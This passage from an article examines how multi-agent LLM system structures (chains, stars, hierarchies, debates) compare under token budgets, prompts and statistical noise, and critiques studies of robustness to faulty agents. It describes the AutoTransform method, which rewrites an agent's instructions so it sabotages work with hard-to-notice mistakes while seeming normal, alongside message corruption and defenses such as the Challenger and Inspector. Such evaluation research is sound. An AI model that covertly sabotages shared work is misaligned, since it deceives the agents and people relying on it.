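| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential steps | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Independent answers, judge picks one | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at every limit except 100 tokens, which left hardly any room to reason. Some models were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark, for example, debate beat the standard single agent by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. The single agent also scored lower than the sequential team when the researchers masked or randomly replaced 70% of the text it was given.

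The ranking of the teams also depends on the token budget. The sequential team, essentially a chain, beat the independent agents by 4.6 points with 1,000 tokens but lost to them by 3.3 points with 10,000.

A token limit can also hurt one structure more than another. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single customer-service agent with a centralized team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy advisor. They capped the number of tokens the team could write per conversation at 5.0 to 6.3 times the single agent's median. The team's success rate was still 28 percentage points lower on average. With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, the single agent succeeded 91.3% of the time and the team 10.7%, and 68% of the team's conversations ran out of tokens. But even the team conversations that finished within the limit succeeded only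 33% of the time, so the limit did not account for the whole gap. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in three of their comparisons, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

### Prompts and output formats

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six model calls per question. On MMLU, a single GPT-4o-mini agent scored 65.3% when given only the question and 80.7% when also told to think step by step. Du and colleagues' fully connected debate scored 74.7%, about 9 points above the first result and 6 below the second. The debating agents were not told to think step by step, and adding that instruction improved the debate too. None of the five methods significantly beat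 the single step-by-step agent in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

In *Multi-Agent Design*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used software that optimized a multi-agent system in three stages. It tried different instructions and worked examples for each agent, then searched for a good arrangement of agents, then adjusted the prompts again to suit that arrangement. The stages added about 6, 3 and 2 points respectively, averaged over eight tasks. The 6 points reflect the move from one agent to a team as well as better prompts, because that stage compares a single agent with an optimized prompt to the best small team with optimized prompts.

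Two of the benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison, because on both the search ended with a structure that the researchers had also tested with ordinary prompts. In that structure, agents answer independently and their answers are combined.

| Score | Competition math (MATH) | Reading and arithmetic (DROP) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, ordinary prompts | 77.3 | 74.1 |
| Repeated self-criticism, ordinary prompts | 79.7 | 71.0 |
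| Debate, ordinary prompts | 78.7 | 71.8 |
| Independent answers, optimized prompts | 84.7 | 90.5 |

With ordinary prompts, the three structures score within about 3 points of each other on each benchmark. Better prompts for the independent agents added 7 points on math and 16 on reading, even though the optimized reading team had five agents instead of nine. Structure mattered more on three other benchmarks with long documents, where debate beat independent answers by 4 to 6 points under ordinary prompts.

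Some frameworks also require agents to write in a fixed format. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, a small model, Qwen-7B, scored 69.9% on common-sense questions without a plan, 74.0% when it first wrote a plan freely, and 37.6% when it had to write the plan in the CrewAI framework's format. The software could not read 41% of the model's formatted plans. The newest models in the study never broke the format. A hierarchy of small models might therefore do badly because its manager makes formatting mistakes, which have little to do with the hierarchy itself.

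### Who gives the answer

Suppose a fully connected team decides by majority vote, while a star-shaped team lets its central agent decide. Each team has five agents that are right 70% of the time, make independent errors, and ignore the messages they receive. The majority vote is right 83.7% of the time, as calculated earlier, and the central agent is right 70% of the time. The fully connected team looks 13.7 points better, although communication had no effect in either team.

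A researcher can separate the two influences by applying both rules to both graphs. This takes no extra model calls if the system records each agent's last answer, because the researcher can count the votes and look up the center's answer from the same run. Comparing published systems does not separate the two influences. Of the five debate methods Zhang and colleagues tested, three use a vote and two use a judge, but the methods also differ in their roles and in when they stop.

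The same share of votes can indicate different levels of accuracy under different graphs. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* compares the size of the majority with how often the majority is right. Among independent agents answering arithmetic questions, the majority was right more often than its size suggested, because the agents that were wrong gave many different answers. Among agents connected in a chain and answering questions from the misconceptions benchmark, it was right less often than its size suggested, because the agents had influenced each other. A rule that accepts any answer with 80% of the votes would therefore be too strict in the first case and too lenient in the second.

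### What the agents can see

A shared workspace can let every agent in a star see everything, as in a fully connected team. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* therefore allowed only direct messages in its coordination experiments. It also used a fully connected graph to represent frameworks that look like stars, in which a central "game master" updates a world that all the agents share.

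The information agents receive also affects how many tokens they use. In the same paper, four agents planned a trip in two frameworks, with the same model and four model calls in each. The agents read 138 tokens in total when each received only what it needed from the step before, and 296 when each also received the state of the shared environment.

Missing information can be more damaging than extra information. In Yang and Shi's centralized team, only the database agent could see the tool definitions, so the orchestrator had to guess what to ask for. The team carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's database changes exactly as ordered. Yang and Shi later showed the orchestrator the definitions without letting it use the tools, which left the graph unchanged. In a small trial of this version, the team carried out 13 of 18 changes exactly as ordered. They did not repeat the main experiment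 with the fix, so nobody knows how much of the 28-point deficit it would remove.

### Roles, team size and models

A hierarchy needs at least a manager and a worker, while all the agents in a debate can have the same job. Job titles alone seem to matter little. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, telling a single agent that it was a data scientist, an engineer or a researcher barely changed its results on five data-analysis tasks. But giving it an expert's procedure raised its score at predicting Yelp ratings from about 42 to at least 96 out of 100. So if a hierarchy does well because its manager hands out a good procedure, a flat team with the same procedure might do as well.

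Team size can change with the graph even when a study appears to hold it constant. In Qian and colleagues' MacNet, for example, denser networks have more critics.

The choice of models can also change how methods rank. Zhang and colleagues ran four debate methods on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, and a mixture in which each response came from one of the two models at random.

| Average score, nine benchmarks | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixture |
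|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

AgentVerse ranked first with GPT-4o-mini and last with the mixture. The other three methods did better with the mixture than with either model alone, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. AgentVerse's lead with GPT-4o-mini also came partly from its tools, which let it run the programs it wrote. It scored 86% on a programming benchmark where the other debate methods scored 63% to 74%.

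### Chance

HumanEval, a common programming benchmark, has 164 problems. If two systems each solve about 70% of 164 problems, and each gets its own random set, the 95% margin for the difference between their scores is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2(0.7)(0.3)}{164}} = 0.099$$

or about 10 percentage points. Two equally good systems would therefore often differ by 5 points. Many reported gaps between graphs are smaller than that, and many of the tests use even fewer questions. With 100 questions, the margin is almost 13 points.

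Running both systems on the same problems narrows the margin, because hard problems then lower both scores and easy ones raise both. Only the problems that one system solves and the other does not affect the difference. If the first system alone solves *b* of the *n* problems and the second alone solves *c*, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its margin is approximately

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

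Suppose both systems solve 98 of the 164 problems, the first alone solves another 18, and the second alone solves another 14. The difference is 2.4 percentage points, and its margin of error is 6.8 points instead of 9.9. The difference is still too small to tell which system is better.

Tran and Kiela tested a single agent and a sequential team on the same 1,175 questions. The agent got 124 right that the team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the agent got wrong, so their accuracy differs by 4.4 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is 3.7 points if one ignores that both systems answered the same questions, and 2.3 points if one accounts for it. Readers can't calculate the smaller margin from two accuracy scores alone, so researchers should also report how often the systems disagreed.

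Comparing more structures makes it more likely that one will win by chance. If five equally good structures are each tested on a separate sample, there is a nearly 30% chance that at least one of the ten pairwise differences exceeds its 95% margin of error. Language models also vary from run to run. When *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* repeated the same tests on 100 math problems five times, accuracy varied by up to 4.1 points, but most of its other results come from single runs. *PACE* estimates that only about 15 of the 53 wins that disappeared against a stronger baseline had originally exceeded the margin of error.

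### A fair test

A test of whether chains, stars, trees and fully connected teams differ in accuracy could look like this:

| Feature | What to do |
|---|---|
| Graph | Vary it, and try several different trees, since "tree" covers many graphs |
| Models, tools and team size | Keep them the same, and shuffle which agent gets which position |
| Prompts | Optimize them for each structure with equal effort, on tasks outside the test |
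| Information | Allow only direct messages, and give every agent the same task description and tool definitions |
| Final answer | Apply both a vote and a designated agent to every run |
| Budget | Count every agent's tokens, and test several limits |
| Baselines | Include a single agent and a vote without communication |
| Tasks | Give every structure the same tasks, from several different fields |

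Prompts written for a debate might put a chain at a disadvantage, although using one set of prompts for all structures would be simpler. If the tasks involve a simulated user, it has to be the same for every structure. In one of Yang and Shi's comparisons, the team and the single agent scored about the same with one simulated customer, but the team led by 10 points with another.

How much compute a baseline should use depends on the claim being tested. *PACE* points out that to show communication helps, a system must beat a baseline that used at least as much compute. To show that communication does not help, it is enough to find a baseline that used no more compute and did at least as well. *PACE* also tests whether the content of messages matters by replacing them with messages about other questions, cut or repeated to the same length. In a debate among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy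 was 56.7% with the real messages and 55.0% with the irrelevant ones, a difference well within the margin of error for 250 questions.

The number of tasks needed to compare two systems depends on the smallest gap that matters. If the systems disagree on a share *d* of the tasks and the true gap between them is *δ*, a test needs about 7.84*d*/*δ*² tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If they disagree on 20% of tasks, the test needs about 630 tasks for a gap of 5 percentage points and about 3,900 for a gap of 2 percentage points.

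Repeating each task three to five times evens out the model's randomness, but it cannot make up for too few tasks. Yang and Shi ran 50 tasks three times for each model and field, and correctly counted them as 50 tasks rather than 150 when calculating their margins of error, which were mostly between 7 and 12 points. Those margins were narrow enough to detect most of the large deficits they found, but too wide to detect the small gaps common between graphs. They also registered their plan in advance and published every later change, which makes it harder to pick a favorable comparison afterward.

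### Differences that belong to the structure

One objection to such a test is that some of these differences are part of the structure itself. Agents in a fully connected team have more to read than agents in a chain, so the two structures cannot use the same total number of tokens and also leave each agent the same number for its own work. In the earlier example of eight agents sharing 24,000 tokens, each agent in a chain has 2,900 tokens left after reading, while each agent in a fully connected team has 2,300. Leaving each agent in the fully connected team 2,900 tokens after reading would raise the team's total to 28,800, or 20% more.

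The objection is correct in this case, and the solution is to report both comparisons. Comparing structures at equal total tokens shows which one makes better use of a fixed budget, which a developer paying for the tokens needs to know. Comparing them at equal work per agent shows whether the additional messages are useful in themselves.

This argument is less convincing for differences that a better design could remove. Yang and Shi count the orders their team of agents failed to carry out among the drawbacks of dividing up the work. But their fix avoided many of these failures without changing the graph, so those failures came from how they had built the team. Likewise, a star can use a vote, and a hierarchy can use the same prompts as a flat team.

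A label can still be useful for predicting how a system behaves, even if the graph does not cause that behavior. If nearly all stars let the center decide, a developer can expect a star to have the weaknesses of a single decision-maker. This works only as long as developers keep building stars that way.

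## The study behind the claim that hierarchies are most robust

The belief that hierarchies are the most robust to faulty agents comes largely from one study, which compared whole systems that differed in many ways besides their structure. Huang and colleagues, who presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, sorted six existing systems under three labels and made one agent in each system faulty. Performance fell least in the hierarchical systems.

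### Six systems under three labels

| Label | System | Tasks | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | All four | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | Code only | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | CAMEL | All four | 2 | Assistant | User |
| Flat | SPP | Code only | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | All four | 3 | Debater | Judge |
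| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | All four | 4 | Solver | Critic |

Self-collaboration passes a programming problem from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In Solo Performance Prompting (SPP), a single model plays several characters. Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) has two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse recruits experts to suit the task.

The four tasks were to solve 164 programming problems from HumanEval, answer 50 arithmetic questions with a hidden trap, translate 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences into English, and match a human verdict on the better reply in each of 80 pairs of chatbot replies. Each task was scored from 0 to 100. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and then on GPT-4o. The healthy agents were not told that another agent was faulty.

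Huang and colleagues made agents faulty in two ways. In the first, AutoTransform, a language model reads an agent's instructions, works out its job, lists mistakes that other agents would be unlikely to notice, and rewrites the instructions so that the agent makes those mistakes while seeming to work normally. The second, AutoInject, leaves the agent unchanged and alters its outgoing messages. By default it alters a fifth of the lines in every message, so a ten-line function reaches the next agent with two bad lines.

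Altering messages guarantees errors, whereas an agent with a rewritten profile can fail at sabotage. For example, some GPT-3.5 agents lost track of their instructions over a long conversation and corrected their mistakes when others asked them to.

### The result and the explanation

| Points lost | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rewritten profile | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
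| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten profile | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The order is the same in all four rows, so the ranking does not depend on one model or on one way of making an agent faulty. The linear average depends heavily on one row, in which linear systems with a rewritten profile scored 30.1 on GPT-4o. That is lower than the 38.2 they scored on GPT-3.5, presumably because GPT-4o followed its instructions to sabotage the work more faithfully.

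The losses also differed by task. In the paper's first version, *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the average loss over the same four conditions, calculated from the scores by task, was 14.3 points on code and 1.9 on translation. One wrong line usually makes a program fail its tests, while a translation with one clumsy phrase still gets most of its score.

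The researchers attribute the ranking to the higher-level agent in a hierarchy, such as MAD's judge, which sees several answers to the same sub-task and can choose a good one. They think a flat team has no agent to make that choice, and a linear team has neither such an agent nor a discussion in which an error might be noticed.

### Three sets of headline figures

Readers may see quite different numbers cited for this result because the paper's abstract changed twice. In the final version, the abstract reports a loss of 5.5% for hierarchies, but the conclusion still reports losses of 12.1% and 9.2%.

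| Version | Hierarchical | Flat | Linear | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23.6% | 49.8% | 46.4% | Share of the code score lost, GPT-3.5, altered messages |
| January 2025 | 9.2% | 26.0% | 31.2% | Share of the average score over all tasks lost, GPT-3.5, altered messages |
| ICML 2025 | 5.5% | 10.5% | 23.7% | Points lost, averaged over both models and both fault methods |

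The figures are compatible. With GPT-3.5, the hierarchical systems averaged 53.0 without a fault. Rewriting a profile lowered that average by 6.43 points, or 12.1%, and altering messages lowered it by 4.88 points, or 9.2%. The 5.5 in the final abstract is in points on a 100-point scale, although it is printed with a percent sign.

The 2024 figures come from code tasks alone. The linear systems' average of 63.1 without a fault is exactly the mean of MetaGPT's 50.0 and Self-collaboration's 76.2 on HumanEval. In that version, the flat systems lost the largest share of their score. The linear systems ranked last only in the later averages, which include the other tasks.

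### Unequal tasks

Self-collaboration and SPP ran only the code task, where faults do the most damage. The published averages are consistent with counting each combination of system and task once. Under that scheme, code makes up two of the five combinations for both the linear and the flat systems, but only two of eight for the hierarchical ones. This makes hierarchies look better than they would if every task counted equally.

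The effect of the weighting can be worked out for altered messages on GPT-3.5, where Huang and colleagues list each system's code score.

| Points lost | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.3 | 31.7 | 15.9 |
| Average of the other three tasks | 9.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Average as published | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Average with equal task weights | 14.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Equal weights reduce the hierarchical systems' lead over the flat ones from 9.2 points to 4.8 but don't change the ranking.

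The evidence from the other three tasks is thinner, with MetaGPT as the only linear system and CAMEL as the only flat one. CAMEL lost 2.4 points on average and the two hierarchical systems lost 1.2, a difference of about one point on tasks with 50, 100 and 80 items. Nearly all the evidence that hierarchies lose less than flat teams in this setting therefore comes from code.

### System by system

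All six systems can be compared directly on code. The errors tested included bugs that make a program compute the wrong result and syntax errors, such as a missing colon, that stop it from running.

| Code score, GPT-3.5 | No fault | Logic bugs | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (linear) | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration (linear) | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| CAMEL (flat) | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
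| SPP (flat) | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD (hierarchical) | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse (hierarchical) | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

With logic bugs, the two hierarchical systems, MAD and AgentVerse, lost 8.5 and 23.2 points respectively. MetaGPT, a linear system, also lost 23.2. The 14.7-point gap between the two hierarchical systems is larger than the 13.4-point gap between the linear and hierarchical averages.

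With syntax errors, the linear systems lost 10.7 points on average and the hierarchical ones lost 12.2, so hierarchies are no longer the most robust. These errors barely affected Self-collaboration because it runs the code through a compiler, which a developer could add to a system with any structure.

For logic bugs, however, the hierarchies' lead is consistent. Huang and colleagues tested eight combinations of how many messages to alter and how many lines to change in each, and the hierarchical pair had the smallest average loss in all eight. In the mildest combination, its lead over the linear pair was about one problem in 164. Flat and linear systems had no consistent order, with flat systems losing more in five of the eight combinations.

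The evidence is less clear for rewritten profiles on code. In the 2024 version, flat systems lost slightly less than hierarchical ones: 13.4 points versus 15.3 with GPT-3.5, and 7.0 versus 7.9 with GPT-4o. But the flat GPT-3.5 average does not fit the January version, in which CAMEL scored 32.5 in this condition. SPP would have needed about 68 to produce the 2024 average, which is more than it scored without a fault. The January version reports no such improvement on code.

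The study tests only two hierarchical systems, however many models and fault rates it uses. If a system's resilience had nothing to do with its label, every ranking of the six systems would be equally likely. The two hierarchical systems would then take the first two places one time in 15, and some pair with a shared label would do so one time in five. More runs make each system's score more reliable, but showing what hierarchies have in common requires testing more systems.

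Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Each system came with its own code and roles, and they write that this "inevitably entangles structural effects with prompt engineering." They kept the systems as their developers had released them, except for adapting prompts to new tasks, and used two systems per label so that differences in prompts would partly average out. Two is a small number for that purpose, and outside the code task the linear and flat labels have only one system each.

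### When a fault helps

With syntax errors, MAD's score on code rose from 62.2 to 67.1. Its score for judging chatbot replies also rose by as much as 12.1% when its messages contained errors. CAMEL improved on the same task, and AgentVerse improved on translation.

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why injected errors can help. First, an obvious error prompts another agent to ask for a correction, and the corrected version may also fix an existing bug. In one CAMEL run, a program for Fibonacci numbers already had a mistake, the injection added another nearby, and the agents repaired both. Second, in a debate, an odd message may stop two copies of the same model from repeating themselves.

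These gains make the average loss harder to interpret. A system that loses 10 points on one task and gains 10 on another has an average loss of zero, as does a system that the fault never affects. Conditional loss, which leaves out gains, would distinguish the two. Some of MAD's apparent resilience may therefore come from errors that helped it move past a poor discussion, rather than from an ability to contain damage.

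### Is a debate with a judge a hierarchy?

The paper describes a hierarchy as a mixture of one-way and mutual communication, as in A→(B↔C). MAD fits this description, since the debaters answer each other and the judge reads both. But the description is loose, because all three pairs of agents in MAD have a channel between them, so MAD is a fully connected graph if direction is ignored. It differs from a discussion among peers in that one agent has the authority to decide.

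The systems the study calls flat fit that label poorly. CAMEL has only two agents, and they are not really equals because the "user" gives the "assistant" instructions. SPP's characters share one model and one context, so by the usual definition it is a single agent. MAD most resembles a discussion among peers, but the study counts it as hierarchical.

The paper's own explanation relies on a different feature, which is that several agents answer the same sub-task. In MAD, the second debater writes a complete answer that the fault does not directly affect, and the judge can choose it. In Self-collaboration and CAMEL, only the faulty agent is assigned to write the code, so the others have to find and repair the error. AgentVerse, which has a solver and a critic, seems closer to these two systems, and it lost far more performance than MAD.

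If the explanation is right, a hierarchy without this duplication, such as a manager with one programmer and one tester, should be fragile. Five independent agents who vote should be robust, because they have the duplication even though they have no hierarchy. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues indeed found a flat workflow more robust than a hierarchical one. Under faults, the flat workflow, which had a second route for evidence, had a 53.0% success rate, compared with 3.2% for the hierarchical workflow, which had no second route.

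### A judge who is never faulty

The main experiment introduced faults only into agents that do the work, never into MAD's judge or AgentVerse's critic. This choice favors hierarchies, since their supposed advantage is a fault-free agent at the top.

Huang and colleagues did test faulty instruction-givers in two other systems. CAMEL scored 25.3 on code with a faulty user and 29.3 with a faulty assistant, and MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. They conclude that faults higher up do more damage, but the differences are only seven or eight problems out of 164. The comparison may also mix two fault methods. The test concerned rewritten profiles, but the scores for the faulty assistant and engineer are identical to those for altered messages.

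*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a faulty central agent is dangerous. It compares errors planted in a manager with errors planted in a worker, using two frameworks with a star-shaped graph. The manager's errors spread further in both frameworks, and in LangGraph they reached the whole system every time. A developer who expects that the manager could also fail can't rely on a test in which only workers fail.

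### Repairing a chain without replacing it

The most informative part of the study for judging the label is an experiment in which Huang and colleagues tried two repairs on two of the weaker systems. The Challenger is an added instruction for each agent to check incoming messages for deliberate errors. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and rewrites any that look wrong.

| Code score, GPT-3.5 | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
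|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, rewritten profile | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration, altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| CAMEL, no fault | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| CAMEL, rewritten profile | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| CAMEL, altered messages | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

A rewritten profile lowered Self-collaboration's score by 32.9 points, and the two repairs together recovered 31.7 of those points (96%). Most of that gain does not require adding an agent. With the Challenger instruction alone, altered messages lowered the chain's score by 4.2 points, less than they lowered either hierarchical system's score on the same problems. The instruction raised the chain's score under that fault by 31.1 points, more than twice the gap between the average linear and the average hierarchical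 system.

Self-collaboration is "linear" both before and after the new instruction, so a developer cannot use the label to predict whether the system will lose 35 points or four. The label could still matter on average if most developers leave such instructions out.

The comparison is limited because the Challenger prompt includes a warning that a saboteur is present, which the agents in the main experiment did not know. When the warning is false, though, it lowers scores by at most 1.6 points in these two systems. The structure may also have changed, since letting an agent reject a message and get a new one in effect gives the chain a return channel. And nobody gave MAD or AgentVerse the same repairs, which might have put them ahead again.

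CAMEL recovered only 55% of the performance it lost when an agent's profile was rewritten. This may be because CAMEL has no tester, so the same instruction triggers fewer useful checks. If so, the value of a repair depends on a system's roles as well as its graph.

### How the claim spread

The study supports the fairly narrow claim that, among six systems available in 2024, the two with a judge or critic in charge lost less performance on average when one worker was faulty. This result held for two models and two kinds of fault. The study was an early attempt to compare how resilient different structures are, and its methods for creating faults can be applied to any system. Its ranking is a good reason to test hierarchies further.

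The conclusion of Huang and colleagues' paper went further and recommended that developers build hierarchical systems, partly because human organizations so often have this form. The lay summary on the paper's conference page describes one boss over a group of peers as the most robust structure, losing about 5% compared with 24% for a chain. The slides for their talk shorten the finding to "Hierarchical structure performs the best with faulty agents." Neither the summary nor the slides mention that the boss was never one of the faulty agents.

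Later papers repeat the claim in general terms. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes hierarchical structures as "most resilient against compromised agents", in a discussion of topology that also covers the Challenger. In computer security, a compromised agent can be any agent that an attacker has taken over, including the one in charge, which would be the sensible target.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) summarizes work on faulty agents as finding "hierarchical oversight more robust than flat peer discussion". "Oversight" describes what a judge contributes better than "hierarchical" alone does. But if the summary refers to Huang and colleagues' experiment, as it appears to, the comparison with peer discussion is misleading, because neither flat system was a discussion among separate, equal agents.

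*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to building such systems, warns that "Titles assigned to the agents establish nothing." It recommends looking at how faults spread as a practical test of a structure, and treats the usual structures as hypotheses that developers still have to test on long software projects.

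## Fault injection in otherwise identical workflows

The six systems that Huang and colleagues compared came from different developers, so their prompts, roles and code differed as well as their structures. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published an experiment that exposed three small workflows, all built in the AutoGen toolkit, to the same faults. The flat workflow was by far the most robust and the hierarchical one did no better than a chain, reversing the order in which Huang and colleagues had ranked flat and hierarchical structures.

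### Three workflows and six faults

| Workflow | Messages | Routes from the worker to the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Planner → worker → verifier → decision agent | One |
| Flat | The same, plus worker → decision agent | Two |
| Hierarchical | Supervisor → worker → supervisor | One |

The sequential and flat workflows differ by one channel, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the graph. The hierarchical workflow differs in more ways, because its supervisor plans, verifies and decides, while three agents share those tasks in the other two workflows.

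The agents worked on 100 tasks from five domains: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Zhou and colleagues ran every task three times with each workflow and each of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B). Including side studies, they did more than 29,000 runs. Software between the agents altered or dropped a message before the recipient read it. In the matched clean runs, messages passed through the same software unchanged.

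The main experiment used six faults. One dropped the request that starts the worker. The other five affected the evidence handoff, the message that carries the worker's findings to the next agent. Depending on the fault, that message disappeared, missed its deadline, lacked required parts, had wrong content, or was replaced by an outdated one. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 took effect.

| Under faults | Sequential | Flat | Hierarchical |
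|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 3.3% | 53.0% | 3.2% |
| Conditional loss, range over models | 96.5–97.2% | 36.8–61.6% | 96.5–97.2% |

### Where the extra channel helps

To find the source of the flat workflow's advantage, Zhou and colleagues also introduced faults into observations, the messages that return results from a tool or website during the worker's task.

| Fault | Flat's lead over sequential | Flat's lead over hierarchical |
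|---|---|---|
| Lost request | 0.5 points or less | 0.5 points or less |
| Lost observation | 0.7 points or less | 0.7 points or less |
| Corrupted observation | 0.3 points or less | 0.3 points or less |
| Lost evidence | 66.5 points | 66.6 points |
| Corrupted evidence | 42.3 points | 41.3 points |

The extra channel runs directly from the worker to the decision agent. If the request never reaches the worker, the worker produces no evidence, and the decision agent receives none by either route. If the evidence is lost on its way to the verifier, the decision agent still receives a copy directly. Zhou and colleagues' software made that copy before applying the fault, so in the main experiment that fault never affected the direct copy.

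The 50-point gap in overall success therefore depends heavily on where the faults were injected, and five of the six affected the one message that the extra channel protects. If the five faults in the table above were equally common, flat's average lead would be about 22 points. The net gain was similar, at 17.5 to 23.4 points, in a mixed set of 1,408 cases that Zhou and colleagues used to compare workflows and models.

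Much of the result also follows from the design. A workflow that has one route and never resends messages is bound to fail when one disappears. On the website administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical workflows succeeded in 0% of runs with lost evidence, whichever model ran them. The scoring rules also produce failures, because some tasks count as solved only if the delivered evidence supports the answer. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required fields, and the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct.

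The extra channel helped more on some tasks than on others. When evidence was lost, the flat workflow succeeded in 93% to 100% of forum runs, depending on the model, but in 0% to 53% of shopping runs. On software repair, it failed every time the evidence arrived with parts missing. The direct channel still carried a complete copy, but that copy is of little use if the agents accept the damaged one.

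Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the workflow with changing the model. Switching to the flat workflow recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching models recovered 0.2% to 4.5%. Both comparisons appear to start from the sequential and hierarchical workflows, where a better model cannot use evidence that never reaches it. Model quality matters a good deal once the evidence gets through, since the choice of model changed the conditional loss by 25 points within the flat workflow.

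### A ten percent chance of losing each message

A simple calculation shows how much these results depend on details that the labels leave out. Suppose each message has an independent 10% chance of getting lost and nobody resends it. A chain of three messages delivers the result with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. If the first agent can also reach the last one directly, delivery fails only if both routes fail:

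$$1 - (1 - 0.9^3)(1 - 0.9) = 0.973$$

A supervisor with one worker gets an answer if both the request and the reply arrive, which happens 81% of the time. If the supervisor asks three workers the same question, the chance that at least one answers is

$$1 - (1 - 0.81)^3 = 0.993$$

Both supervisors run a hierarchical system, but one ends up without an answer 19% of the time and the other 0.7%.

| Arrangement | Chance that the result arrives |
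|---|---|
| Chain of three messages | 72.9% |
| Chain with a direct channel from the second agent to the last | 88.3% |
| Chain with a direct channel from the first agent to the last | 97.3% |
| Chain whose agents resend a lost message once | 97.0% |
| Supervisor with one worker | 81.0% |
| Supervisor with three workers on the same question | 99.3% |
| Supervisor with three workers on different parts, all needed | 53.1% |

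The second row is the flat workflow in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Both of its routes depend on the first message, so its success rate cannot exceed 90%. The third row has the same number of channels but protects every message.

The last two rows have the same graph. Giving three workers the same question makes the team more reliable than one worker, while dividing the question among them makes it less reliable, because losing any one of six messages leaves the answer incomplete. In this case, knowing every channel in the graph is not enough to predict how the team responds to lost messages.

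The calculation assumes that messages fail independently and that the supervisor always works. Three workers give no more protection than one against an outage that cuts them all off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that losing the orchestrator does more damage than losing a worker. If the supervisor crashes 10% of the time, the chance of an answer from three workers falls from 99.3% to 89.4%, and adding more workers cannot raise it above 90%.

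### Recovery without another channel

A workflow can also recover by repeating a step. On the website administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical workflows still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing an observation, because the worker could look at the page again. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 such runs with the DeepSeek model. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. This kind of recovery was not possible at the evidence handoff, because the worker had finished looking by then.

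Deliberate repairs worked in the same way. In a separate study of protections, resending messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when a message went missing or arrived twice. When evidence was incomplete or corrupted, the workflow instead had to check it and fetch it again from the source. With both protections, the sequential workflow went from 0 to 18 successes in 18 runs when only the first handoff was corrupted, but it had no successes when the same fault also hit the repeated deliveries. The flat workflow still succeeded in all 18 runs under that broader fault, but failed in every run when the fault also reached its direct channel.

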